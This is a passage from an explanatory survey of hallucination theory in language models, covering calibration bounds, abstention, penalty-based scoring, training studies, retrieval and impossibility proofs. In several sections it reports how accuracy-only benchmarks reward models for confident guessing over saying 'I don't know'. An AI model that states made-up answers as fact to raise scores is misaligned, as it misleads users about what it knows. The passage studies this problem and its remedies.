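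The error rate is the share of all responses that are wrong, so it falls whenever the model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. The 2 in the second term is the number of valid responses to a question, which are the correct answer and "I don't know".

The sampling term is much larger than in the 2023 bound. If the singleton rate is 0.40, the answers are birthdays and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 38% with 100 million training examples and about 28% with one million. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is 0.90, so the bound gives no minimum.

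The proof combines the link between generating and classifying answers, described earlier, with an argument about the order of events. If the training data never answer a question, they contain no information about its answer, so the proof can treat the correct answer as if it were chosen at random after training. The model therefore cannot tell the correct answer from the others better than by chance, whatever it has learned.

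The proof also needs a version of the missing mass that allows for abstention. Kalai and colleagues use the probability that the next training example contains an answer to a question not yet answered in the data. To show that the singleton rate estimates this probability, they treat every "I don't know" in the data as the same item. Abstentions then add at most one to the count of items seen once, so Turing's estimate still works.

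### A calibrated model that abstains and still errs

Suppose half of all questions are about birthdays that do not appear in the training data, and 80% of examples drawn from the training distribution include an answer, whatever the kind of question. The probability that the next example gives an unseen birthday is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. In a large training set, the singleton rate is close to this probability.

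Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that fits the example. When the training data contain the birthday, it gives that date 80% of the time and abstains 20%, as the text does. When the training data don't contain the birthday, it also abstains 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. Nearly all of those guesses are wrong, so it errs on about 40% of all questions.

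The algorithm's δ is zero because responses above the threshold make up 60% of its output and 60% of the responses in the training distribution. The threshold for birthdays is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Each guessed date has a probability of 0.8/365, or about 0.22%, so only the memorised answers and the abstentions are above the threshold.

Now suppose that a model abstains on every unseen birthday and otherwise behaves in the same way. It makes no errors. All of its responses lie above the threshold, compared with 60% of those in the training distribution, so its δ is 0.4. The right-hand side of the bound falls just below zero, and the theorem allows the model to be error-free. Between these two cases, each percentage point of error that the model avoids adds 0.01 to δ:

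| How often the model abstains on unseen birthdays | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the training text | about 40% | 0 |
| 60% | about 20% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.4 |

A model's overall abstention rate does not show whether the bound still applies to it. Suppose the model still abstains on 20% of all questions, but never on questions it can answer. It can then abstain on 40% of the unseen birthdays, which lowers its error rate to about 30%. In the training text, by contrast, abstentions are equally common on questions the model can and cannot answer, so they do little to prevent errors.

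The fact that language models can abstain does not by itself show that they avoid the bound. A base model can abstain too, but pretraining doesn't reward it for abstaining more often than people do in its training text. People who don't know a stranger's birthday mostly write nothing about it, so the model probably sees few abstentions on such facts. Developers have to add abstentions in post-training or with instructions.

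### What imperfect abstention costs

The error-free model in the example identifies exactly which birthdays were missing from its training data. A real model has to detect this, and when it makes a mistake, it either makes up a birthday or declines to give one it could have answered correctly.

Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions. A detector flags 90% of the questions the model does not know and 10% of those it does, and the model abstains whenever a question is flagged. Of every 100 questions, the model answers 45 of the 50 it knows, guesses at 5 of the 50 it does not know, and abstains on the other 50. Practically all of the guesses are wrong, so about 45% of its responses are correct, 5% are wrong and 50% are abstentions.

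Without the detector, the model would answer 50% of the questions correctly and 50% wrongly. Abstention therefore removes nine tenths of the errors but also a tenth of the correct answers. Coverage falls from 100% to 50%, and the share of answers that are right rises from 50% to 90%.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

On a test that counts only correct answers, this improvement looks like a decline. The model that always guesses scores 50 and the one with the detector scores 45.

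Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test with binary grading, where each response earns 1 or 0 and an abstention always earns 0. This is true whatever the test-taker believes about the answers, because some response earns the point, so at least one has a positive chance of earning it, while an abstention has none. A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than zero. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess among four options earns an average of a quarter of a point.

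Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a "fair" response containing a hallucination. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

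Errors in the answer key add to the problem. Ravikumar cites an audit that found mistakes in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. When the key is wrong, a model gets a point for giving the same wrong answer and nothing for abstaining.

A separate hallucination test may not change a developer's incentives much. Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with the habit of opening responses with "Certainly". One test for that habit is enough to discourage it, because dropping the word has little effect on a model's other scores. But abstaining loses points on nearly every major benchmark, so they want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

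This explains why a developer might prefer a model that guesses, but it does not show how much of the hallucination in today's chatbots comes from benchmarks. Ravikumar separates several ways scoring could matter. Developers may train a model directly on a benchmark, which gives it no reward for declining to answer. More often, they use scores to choose which model to release. They also decide how cautious the finished product should be, and benchmarks have less influence on that decision.

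The best evidence concerns training. Ravikumar cites work by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, which involved no tools, made models more likely to call tools that were not available. In a study by Kirichenko and colleagues, training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average across two pairs of models. Both results suggest that rewarding only correct answers can teach a model to answer when it should not. Neither study measures how leaderboards affect what companies release.

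### Penalties and stated thresholds

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer that has a probability c of being right then earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The preprint misprints the middle value as 2, which would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary binary grading.

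The table applies these penalties to the earlier example, in points per 100 questions. The last row adds a hypothetical stricter detector, which flags 99% of the questions whose answers the model does not know and 40% of those whose answers it does know.

| Model | Correct / wrong / abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 | 0 | −100 | −400 |
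| Detector (90% and 10%) | 45 / 5 / 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Stricter detector (99% and 40%) | 30 / 0.5 / 69.5 | 30 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 |

Each of the three models scores highest at some penalty, so a test with an undisclosed penalty cannot identify the best one. Developers would also have trouble agreeing on the right penalty, since the harm a wrong answer causes depends on who asks and why. If each question states its threshold, a single model can adjust to each one, and the exact thresholds matter less. Kalai and colleagues note that some exams for people, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT, state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions.

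At every threshold, a model that adjusts correctly answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. (The preprint's definition mistakenly reverses this, with the model abstaining when its chance is above the threshold.) An auditor can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. This doesn't require the model to state a percentage or the auditor to add up the probabilities of every wording of an answer.

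Behavioural calibration differs from the calibration in the bounds and often conflicts with it. In the birthday example, a model that follows a confidence threshold of 0.75 abstains on every unseen birthday, since a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It also answers every question about a seen birthday, whereas a fifth of the training responses to those questions are abstentions. All of the model's responses have a probability above 1/364, but those responses make up only 50% of the training distribution (40% are answers about seen birthdays and 10% are abstentions on unseen ones), so its δ is 0.5. Training a model to respect stated thresholds therefore moves it away from the condition under which the theorem implies errors.

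### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

The *Nature* paper adds an experiment with these scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues asked four frontier models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining, including some that stated the penalty for a wrong answer. They also checked consistency, taking disagreement between a model's answers as a sign that it was guessing. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would fail such a check.

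If a check like this only replaces answers with abstentions, it can lower a model's accuracy score but cannot raise it. Some of the withheld answers will be right by luck, and the test gives no credit for withholding wrong ones. If the test penalizes wrong answers, the check raises the score when enough of the withheld answers are wrong. However, a consistency check cannot catch an error that a model repeats every time.

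The experiment produced negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A model's score is negative at a penalty of 3 if fewer than 75% of its answers are right, and at a penalty of 9 if fewer than 90% are. A model with a negative score would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question, which earns zero. So stating the penalty is not enough to make a model abstain as often as it should. The model may misjudge its chance of being right, or may judge it well and answer anyway.

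Like other benchmark results, these scores depend on the choice of questions and do not measure the minimum in the theorem. But the pattern also appears outside SimpleQA. Ravikumar cites an index by Jackson and colleagues that deducts one point for each wrong answer. Only three of its 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

### Prompting and training models to abstain

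Three studies from 2026 show how far prompting or training can improve abstention. For each, the table gives the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that the model withheld by abstaining. For the invented detector, these shares were 90% and 10%.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed only the prompt. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, fine-tuned models on examples of abstention. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining.

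| Study and model | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 90% | 10% | 45% / 5% / 50% |
| Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 64% | 19% | 36% / 20% / 44% |
| Asaria and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 43% | 32% / 6% / 62% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B | 68% | 29% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Zong and colleagues measured the two shares directly, by making the model give its best guess after each abstention. The shares in the last two rows come from comparing each model before and after training, and are accurate only if training did not change the answers. The studies used different questions, so the table does not rank the methods. In all three studies, the models withheld a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but none matched the invented detector on both shares.

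#### Prompting alone

Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, many of which concern little-known people and things. Without any instruction about abstaining, the model answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. They also tested a prompt that asked for a confidence score, gave principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and stated payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". With this prompt, the model answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong.

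A simpler prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a stronger effect. GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to 29%, with 22% of its answers wrong, and Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering, with a coverage of 0.2%. Zong and colleagues regard this as excessive. For Llama it clearly is, but for GPT-5 mini it depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the announced payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence, but only 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers under Zong and colleagues' own prompt were right. With those payoffs, it scores about 0.34 points per question under their prompt and about 0.45 under the simpler one, compared with 0.40 for always abstaining.

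GPT-5 mini also benefited least from the full prompt. Letting it answer every question and then discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than the prompt at the same coverage. Averaged over the three models they tested, Zong and colleagues' prompt separated right from wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative at equal coverage. This measure combines the two shares in the table.

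#### Fine-tuning on the model's own doubt

Training a model to abstain usually requires knowing which questions it gets wrong. Asaria and colleagues tried to do without this information. They recorded the average log-probability a model gave to the words of its own answer to each question, then trained it to respond "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer to the rest.

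For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, with the model answering 38% of the questions. Across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, there was no detectable difference between this method and one that used the correct answers to decide when the model should abstain. This is encouraging for developers who lack labelled data, but each result comes from a single training run, and small differences could have gone unnoticed. Training the model harder on the doubtful questions, instead of teaching it to abstain on them, did not reduce hallucination.

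The method cannot catch wrong answers that the model is confident in, and it trains the model to repeat them. Asaria and colleagues report that the model gives such answers to 36% of all questions and that useful abstentions outnumber wasted ones by about seven to one. Neither figure fits their main results, where Llama-3.1-8B answers only 38% of the questions and gets about 6% of all questions wrong, so both probably come from a different setting.

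The remaining errors were concentrated on obscure subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 89% on the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% on the most popular. The bound predicts errors on facts about such obscure subjects, and fine-tuning helped by making the model decline these questions, not by teaching it the answers.

#### Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Jha and colleagues trained two small models on medical entrance questions with four options and an added "I don't know". The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and r for "I don't know", and they varied r. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

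With r at 0.3, the break-even point is 65%. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. At the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. Its accuracy before training was only 46.8%, so answering everything would have scored about −0.06 points per question, while abstaining on everything scored 0.3. This is what one would expect if a model cannot tell which of its answers are right, because it then scores best by either answering everything or answering nothing. With r at −0.5, the break-even point is 25%, no higher than the chance that a blind guess is right, and neither model abstained.

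Before training, Granite answered 46% of open-ended mathematics problems correctly and 54% incorrectly, and abstained on only 0.03%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a model already produces, and after training with r at −0.25, Granite never abstained. To give it some abstentions to reinforce, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with r at −0.5, it answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

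The tests had only about 100 questions each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The trained models in both studies were also small, and larger ones may recognise their errors better. Asaria and colleagues found that the log-probability signal became more reliable with size among the Llama models, but that the largest Qwen3 model had the least reliable signal of its family.

Coverage figures from different studies are comparable only if they count the same thing. Ravikumar distinguishes abstaining for lack of knowledge from refusing for safety reasons, as when a model declines to help with a weapon. A study that combines the two overstates how often the model abstains because it lacks knowledge. He proposes that benchmarks report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, which would also let readers apply the penalty that suits their use.

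### Would users accept frequent abstention?

People may not want to use a chatbot even if it has a good detector. The chatbot in the earlier example declines half of all questions. A competitor that answers everything will look more helpful, because users cannot easily tell which of its answers are wrong. If a company loses customers each time its chatbot declines to answer, it has a reason to keep some hallucinations.

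Of the 50 abstentions in the example, 45 replace an answer that would have been wrong, so the user loses nothing by them. The other five withhold a correct answer, and a better detector would reduce their number without adding errors. Present methods do worse than the example. The models in the table withheld between 19% and 43% of their correct answers, so their users would have good grounds to complain.

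How often a model should abstain also depends on what the answer is for. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person asking how long they have to file a claim. A confident wrong answer could lose them the case, while a wrong guess in a pub quiz does almost no harm. A stated threshold would let one chatbot serve both the injured person and the quiz player if its answers followed the threshold. The SimpleQA scores give reason to doubt that they would.

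Besides saying "I don't know", a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask the user a question, as Kalai and colleagues mention. If it is unsure of a date, it can say "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The vaguer answer is still useful and more likely to be true. Such partial answers are harder to score than right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and Kalai and colleagues concede that these three categories are incomplete.

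These replies do not show how much abstention users will tolerate. The three studies of prompting and training scored answers to test questions but did not measure whether people preferred the more cautious model. A company may decide that its customers want guesses, but the resulting hallucinations would come from that decision and not from the theorem, which allows a model to abstain on every question it cannot answer.

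## Checking what retrieval and tools change

By abstaining, a model can avoid making a false statement about a birthday it never saw in training, but the user still doesn't learn the birthday. With search, the model may find it. The bounds for arbitrary facts don't cover a system that searches, because they limit what a model can get right from its training data alone.

The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In other systems, the model itself decides when to search the web and which pages to open.

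### Where the information comes from

Both proofs assume the model has no evidence about which unseen statements are true. That assumption fails once a system finds a stranger's obituary, which makes one date far more likely than the other 364.

Retrieval makes a difference only when it supplies information that the training documents lack. Suppose a developer builds a database from the training documents alone. The model and its database are still the output of an algorithm applied to those documents, and the 2023 theorem covers every such algorithm. Kalai and Vempala's algorithm that reaches the bound has, in effect, a perfect database of the training facts, and it still hallucinates at about the monofact rate.

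A database of this type can still remove other errors. Kalai and Vempala write that their analysis justifies consulting a fact database while the model generates text, even one built solely from training data. They mean facts that appear several times in the training data, such as references, for which the bound sets little or no minimum hallucination rate. If a model gets these wrong because it stored them badly, a database can correct it. For example, suppose 60% of questions concern facts in the training data, and the model gets one in twenty of those questions wrong for this reason. The database could remove these errors, which make up 3% of all answers. It would not help with the other 40% of questions, which need an outside source such as a public register or a live search engine.

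An outside source can also be more recent than the training data, so search can reduce errors caused by outdated data. The 2023 theorem does not count these errors.

Outside information can also enter during training. Kalai and colleagues cite an algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues that can query a checker, such as a person, about whether a statement is valid. It needs only a reasonable amount of data to minimise hallucination, but it is not computationally efficient.

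### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

As a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers to questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" in a database, uses a calculator for sums such as "3 + 8", and otherwise responds "I don't know". The system never states anything false as long as the database is correct.

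This program is formally a language model because it assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt, giving one response a probability of 1. The general inequality from the 2025 preprint therefore applies to it, and an example shows that the program's behavior is consistent with the inequality. Suppose the database and calculator cover 40% of questions, and the training text always gives the correct answer. All of the program's responses lie above the probability threshold, but they match only 40% of the training responses, so δ is 0.6. Used as a classifier, the program wrongly rejects the correct answers to the other 60% of questions. These answers make up 30% of the test examples, so twice the misclassification rate is also 0.6. The two terms cancel, so the inequality sets no minimum error rate.

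The example depends on the program being able to abstain. Its tools only increase the share of questions it can answer correctly. If it had to make up answers to the 60% of questions it could not look up or calculate, it would get most of them wrong.

The calculator helps with systematic errors, which the 2023 bound does not cover. A model that can run code can avoid more of them. Kalai and colleagues note that search may not help with letter counting, but a one-line program counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly. The model still has to choose the right calculation. If it adds two numbers it should have multiplied, the calculator will return a correct sum, but the final answer will be wrong. Code also cannot solve problems too hard for any practical computer, such as breaking secure encryption.

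### Errors about a supplied document

A closed-domain hallucination is an error about a text that the user supplies, such as an article to summarise or translate. The 2023 bound concerns open-domain hallucinations, where the model has no such text and relies on its training. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, since a developer can check the output against the source and discard any version that fails. They add that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a greater reduction in closed-domain than in open-domain hallucinations, which fits this view.

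This argument does not show that such errors are rare. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models invent details even when told to use only the source. Discarding bad drafts works only as well as the check that identifies them. If 10 of 100 summaries contain an error and the checker catches nine of them without rejecting any good ones, one of the remaining 91 still contains an error.

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) presents *DDR-Bench*, a benchmark that tests how well models explore a database and report what they find. The hallucination rate was zero for most of the models tested and below 5% for the rest. The benchmark counts as hallucinations statements that are true but do not follow from the database. In company accounts, for example, models sometimes attributed a financial change to an acquisition when the data did not support that explanation. The bounds' definition of hallucination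 excludes true statements, so the result shows that the models mostly kept to the data they were given, but not how often they made false statements about it.

The closed-domain argument also applies to search. Once a system has found a page with the right answer, it only has to read the page correctly, and neither bound for arbitrary facts implies that it must misread it.

### Does the 2025 analysis cover systems that search?

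In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues state that their error analysis applies to "search-and-retrieval language models". This is compatible with the claim that search takes a system outside the premises, because that claim concerns the preprint's bound for arbitrary facts, not its general inequality.

The bound for arbitrary facts, which uses the singleton rate, covers any algorithm that learns from N training examples. A system that gets answers from somewhere else is not such an algorithm, so its error rate can be far below the singleton rate even if δ is zero. The general inequality, in which the minimum error rate is roughly twice the misclassification rate minus δ, holds wherever a model's responses come from, including a search engine. But search can lower the misclassification rate. If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, the classifier built from it does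 no better than a coin flip. If search returns a page with the date, the system gives that date nearly all of the probability. The classifier then accepts the right date and rejects nearly all the others, so its misclassification rate on that question falls from about one half to almost zero, which lowers the minimum error rate.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that search helps models recognise false statements. With web search results, five Qwen3 models became better at detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations, and were less often uncertain. The stronger models gained little, while the weaker ones gained more but could still do worse with search than the best models did without it. These models judged statements explicitly, whereas the theorem's classifier compares the probability of a response with a threshold. The study therefore supports the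 mechanism but does not provide a misclassification rate for the inequality.

The calibration gap δ also needs a new estimate. The argument that δ is small applies to models that minimise cross-entropy on their training text. There is no similar reason to expect a system that takes its answers from web pages to give each response as often as it appears in the training text.

If search finds nothing, the classifier is still guessing. Kalai and colleagues say that search and reasoning "are not panaceas", partly because a test that counts only correct answers still rewards a guess after a failed search.

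### A worked example

Suppose 40% of questions ask for birthdays that are missing from the training data, and the model answers all the others correctly. Search finds the birthday for 75% of these questions, or 30% of all questions. The model misreads 5% of the birthdays found, so it gets 1.5% of all questions wrong. Search finds nothing for the remaining 10% of all questions. If the system has to answer those anyway, nearly all of its guesses are wrong and its total error rate is about 11.5%, compared with 1.5% if it abstains.

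The table compares these two systems with two that cannot search. The last column gives the minimum from the general inequality, assuming that the training text always gives the correct answer, that guesses are spread evenly over the 365 dates, and that misreading a given page always produces the same wrong date, such as the date of death.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Minimum error rate |
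|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, always answers | 60% | 40% | 0% | about 39% |
| No search, abstains on every missing birthday | 60% | 0% | 40% | none |
| Search, always answers | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% | about 9.5% |
| Search, abstains when it finds nothing | 88.5% | 1.5% | 10% | none |

For the system that searches and always answers, the minimum comes almost entirely from the 10% of questions where search fails. Misreadings add very little because a system that reads a page correctly 95% of the time still assigns most of the probability to the right date. For the system that searches and abstains, the inequality sets no minimum because δ rises to 0.10.

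The system that abstains but doesn't search has the lowest error rate in the table, but it answers only 60% of the questions. Adding search mainly lets it answer more of them, increasing correct answers by 28.5 percentage points and errors by 1.5 points.

The system without search would also need to know exactly which birthdays it had never seen. With search, an empty result provides this information, but real search engines usually return something. Suppose that in half of the failed searches, the first result is about another person with the same name, and the system reports that person's birthday. Its error rate rises from 1.5% to 6.5%. Halving the rate of misreading would lower the error rate by only 0.75 percentage points, so in this example, recognising failed searches would prevent far more errors than reading more carefully.

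### What retrieval leaves

Even with a search engine, a system can still give a false answer for four main reasons:

- Nobody has recorded the fact in a place the system can reach. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues give unlisted birthdays as an example of questions that will remain unanswerable despite web search.
- The source is false, or several sources disagree. A system can read a page perfectly and repeat its mistake.
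- The model misreads a correct source, or uses a page about the wrong person.
- The model does not search, or searches for the wrong thing.

A model can avoid an error about an unrecorded fact only by abstaining or giving a vaguer answer. Benchmarks of factual questions probably understate this problem, because whoever writes the answer key must have found each answer somewhere. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues note that some models reach almost 100% accuracy on simple tests such as SimpleQA. In real use, some information is unavailable, and some questions are too ambiguous to answer without asking the user what they mean.

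Mohsin and colleagues argue that retrieval has a theoretical limit because the prompt holds a limited amount of text, the ranking of passages is noisy, and answers may depend only weakly on the passages. They claim that as a system retrieves more passages, those passages carry less information about the target. This would limit how many questions retrieval can help a model answer, but it would not by itself force the model to state a falsehood, since the model could abstain when the passages do not settle the question.

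Failure to search is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the chatbot's answer may look the same whether or not it searched. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT gave a wrong title and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different wrong title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. None of the models had searched the web. A search could well have found the dissertation title, unlike a private person's birthday.

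It is less clear whether the three chatbots that wrongly explained the abbreviation PGGB in the *Nature* version had searched the web. According to the methods section, the models "chose to (or did not have access to) search the web". The phrase in brackets suggests that the word "not" is missing after "chose". If so, the models answered from memory, and their errors are not evidence that search failed.

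### The same models with and without search

OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a system card from August 2025, compares the hallucination rates of several models with web browsing on and off. The LongFact prompts are requests for long answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and the FActScore prompts are requests for biographies. The table gives the rates for three of the models.

| Model | Browsing | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
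|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | on | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | on | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | off | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | on | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Browsing reduced hallucinations most on biographies. On FActScore, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate for o4-mini of 37.7% without browsing and 5.1% with it, a reduction of about 86%. The rates for o3 and gpt-5-thinking fell by about three quarters. On questions about concepts, the two larger models improved much less and o4-mini got slightly worse.

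This roughly matches the theory, since biographies contain many dates and places that nobody can infer, while general concepts appear in many documents. But OpenAI did not measure how often any of these facts appeared in the training data. A model may also make claims that are easier to get right when it can browse, which could explain part of the improvement.

The choice of model can matter more than access to search. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, which reprints part of a *Nature* news report, gives error rates on LongFact-Objects of 1.1% for the older GPT-4o without browsing and 5.1% for o3 with browsing. In a separate test described in the report, GPT-5 had no internet access and got 39% of citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o. Kalai and Vempala recommend using a database for facts like citations, and most AI tools for literature reviews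 can check academic databases, according to the report.

Errors were more common in ordinary use than on these tests. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were incorrect. It also found that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's contained at least one major incorrect claim. The chart does not include the same traffic without browsing, so it does not show how many errors search prevented.

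Long research tasks leave more room for error. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tested systems that search the web over many steps, and counted a task as a hallucination if the answer lacked support or cited an invalid source. OpenAI Deep Research, the best system, hallucinated on 23% of tasks, and every other system did so on at least 50%. These rates are per task, so they aren't comparable to error rates for single claims. If an answer contained 20 independent claims, each with a 1.3% chance of being wrong, it would contain at least one error about 23% of the time. An unsupported answer may also happen to be true. But *Mind2Web 2* describes its figures as likely underestimates, because hallucination may have contributed to other kinds of error that it did not count.

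Search can also affect the measurement. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of three-turn conversations, tests GPT and Claude models with and without web search and uses another model with web search to check their responses. When the checker looked up a single function call from a piece of code, it could wrongly report that the function did not exist, which inflated the hallucination rate. For code, the benchmark therefore lets the checker read the whole response and reports the share of responses with an error. Readers comparing hallucination rates across studies should check whether each study counts claims, responses or whole tasks, and how it treats statements the checker finds no evidence for.

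## Telling the bound apart from other impossibility proofs

The bound for arbitrary facts doesn't cover a system that searches, but someone may still cite a different theorem to argue that its errors are inevitable. Most of the other theorems are about whether a model can be right on every possible input, not how often it is wrong.

A reader can usually tell where a claim comes from by its vocabulary. Calibration, the missing mass and facts seen once are terms from Kalai and Vempala's bound. Phrases such as "any computable model" and "regardless of architecture", or a mention of the halting problem, come from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. "Breadth", "mode collapse" and "in the limit" come from the theory of language generation.

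### A wrong answer for every computable model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns one output for every input string. A "ground truth" function gives the only correct output for each string, and the model learns from examples of it. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one of the infinitely many possible strings wrong.

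Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal method. They list all the models in question, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1 and so on, and number all possible input strings in the same way. They then define a ground truth in which the correct output for string 0 differs from model 0's output, the correct output for string 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one string.

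A small change to the construction makes every model on the list wrong on infinitely many strings. If the correct output for string n differs from the output of every model numbered n or lower, model 5 is wrong on string 5 and on every later string. The list can contain every model that runs in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all existing language models. For any other computable model, they apply the argument to that model alone.

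The proof fixes the models first and then builds a ground truth to contradict them. It therefore shows that no model can learn every possible ground truth, but not that a model must fail on a particular one, such as the rules of spelling. An appendix to the same paper proves that if a program can list all the candidate ground truths, some model can learn any of them perfectly from a finite number of examples.

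The theorem gives no error rate. Xu and colleagues note that a model can make any finite number of mistakes during training and still count as hallucination-free under their definition, as long as the mistakes eventually stop. They treat abstention less consistently. Under their formal definition, "I don't know" is a wrong output unless the ground truth requires it, but they accept in their discussion that a model that never answers does not hallucinate.

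Xu and colleagues also asked models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b, a task whose running time grows exponentially with the length. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded up to length 6 and failed at length 7. They present this result as support for their theory, but there are only 128 strings of length 7, and a simple program can print them almost instantly. The failure therefore shows a weakness of the models of 2023 and 2024 rather than a limit on computation.

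### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues strengthen the diagonal result and then argue that it hardly matters in practice. They construct a single ground truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. No program can compute this ground truth, because that program would be a model that makes none.

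They also prove that, for any ground truth, the probability of hallucinating on a randomly drawn question can be made arbitrarily small with enough training data. The training answers must all be acceptable, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as those the model will face.

The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If we flip a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many outcomes take more than 20 flips, but their total probability is about one in a million.

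The positive proof relies on a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the training questions with their answers and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough data, it stores nearly every short question, and long questions are rare. But if questions are written with 27 symbols and 99% of them have at most 20 characters, the paper's formula requires about 10^34 training examples to bring the hallucination probability below 3% with 97% confidence.

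The theorem by Suzuki and colleagues shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors users see, because the argument applies equally to a model that errs once in a billion questions. The theorem does not show that developers can make hallucination negligible with the data they have, and Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the program for practical use.

None of this contradicts the calibration bound. Rote Memorizer errs only on questions missing from its training data, so its error rate is at most the missing mass of questions. With 10^34 examples, the missing mass would be tiny, and the minimum hallucination rate set by the calibration bound would also be close to zero. With realistic amounts of data, the missing mass for arbitrary facts can be large. The training documents in Kalai and Vempala's result are a truthful sample from the same distribution that defines the facts,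 so Suzuki and colleagues are mistaken in describing it as a result about training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world.

### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that a model can eventually stop producing invalid text, so citing their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable reverses its conclusion. In their setting, a "language" is a set of valid strings. The model is given a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and receives more and more strings from one of them, without being told which. After some finite time, their algorithm produces only new strings that are valid.

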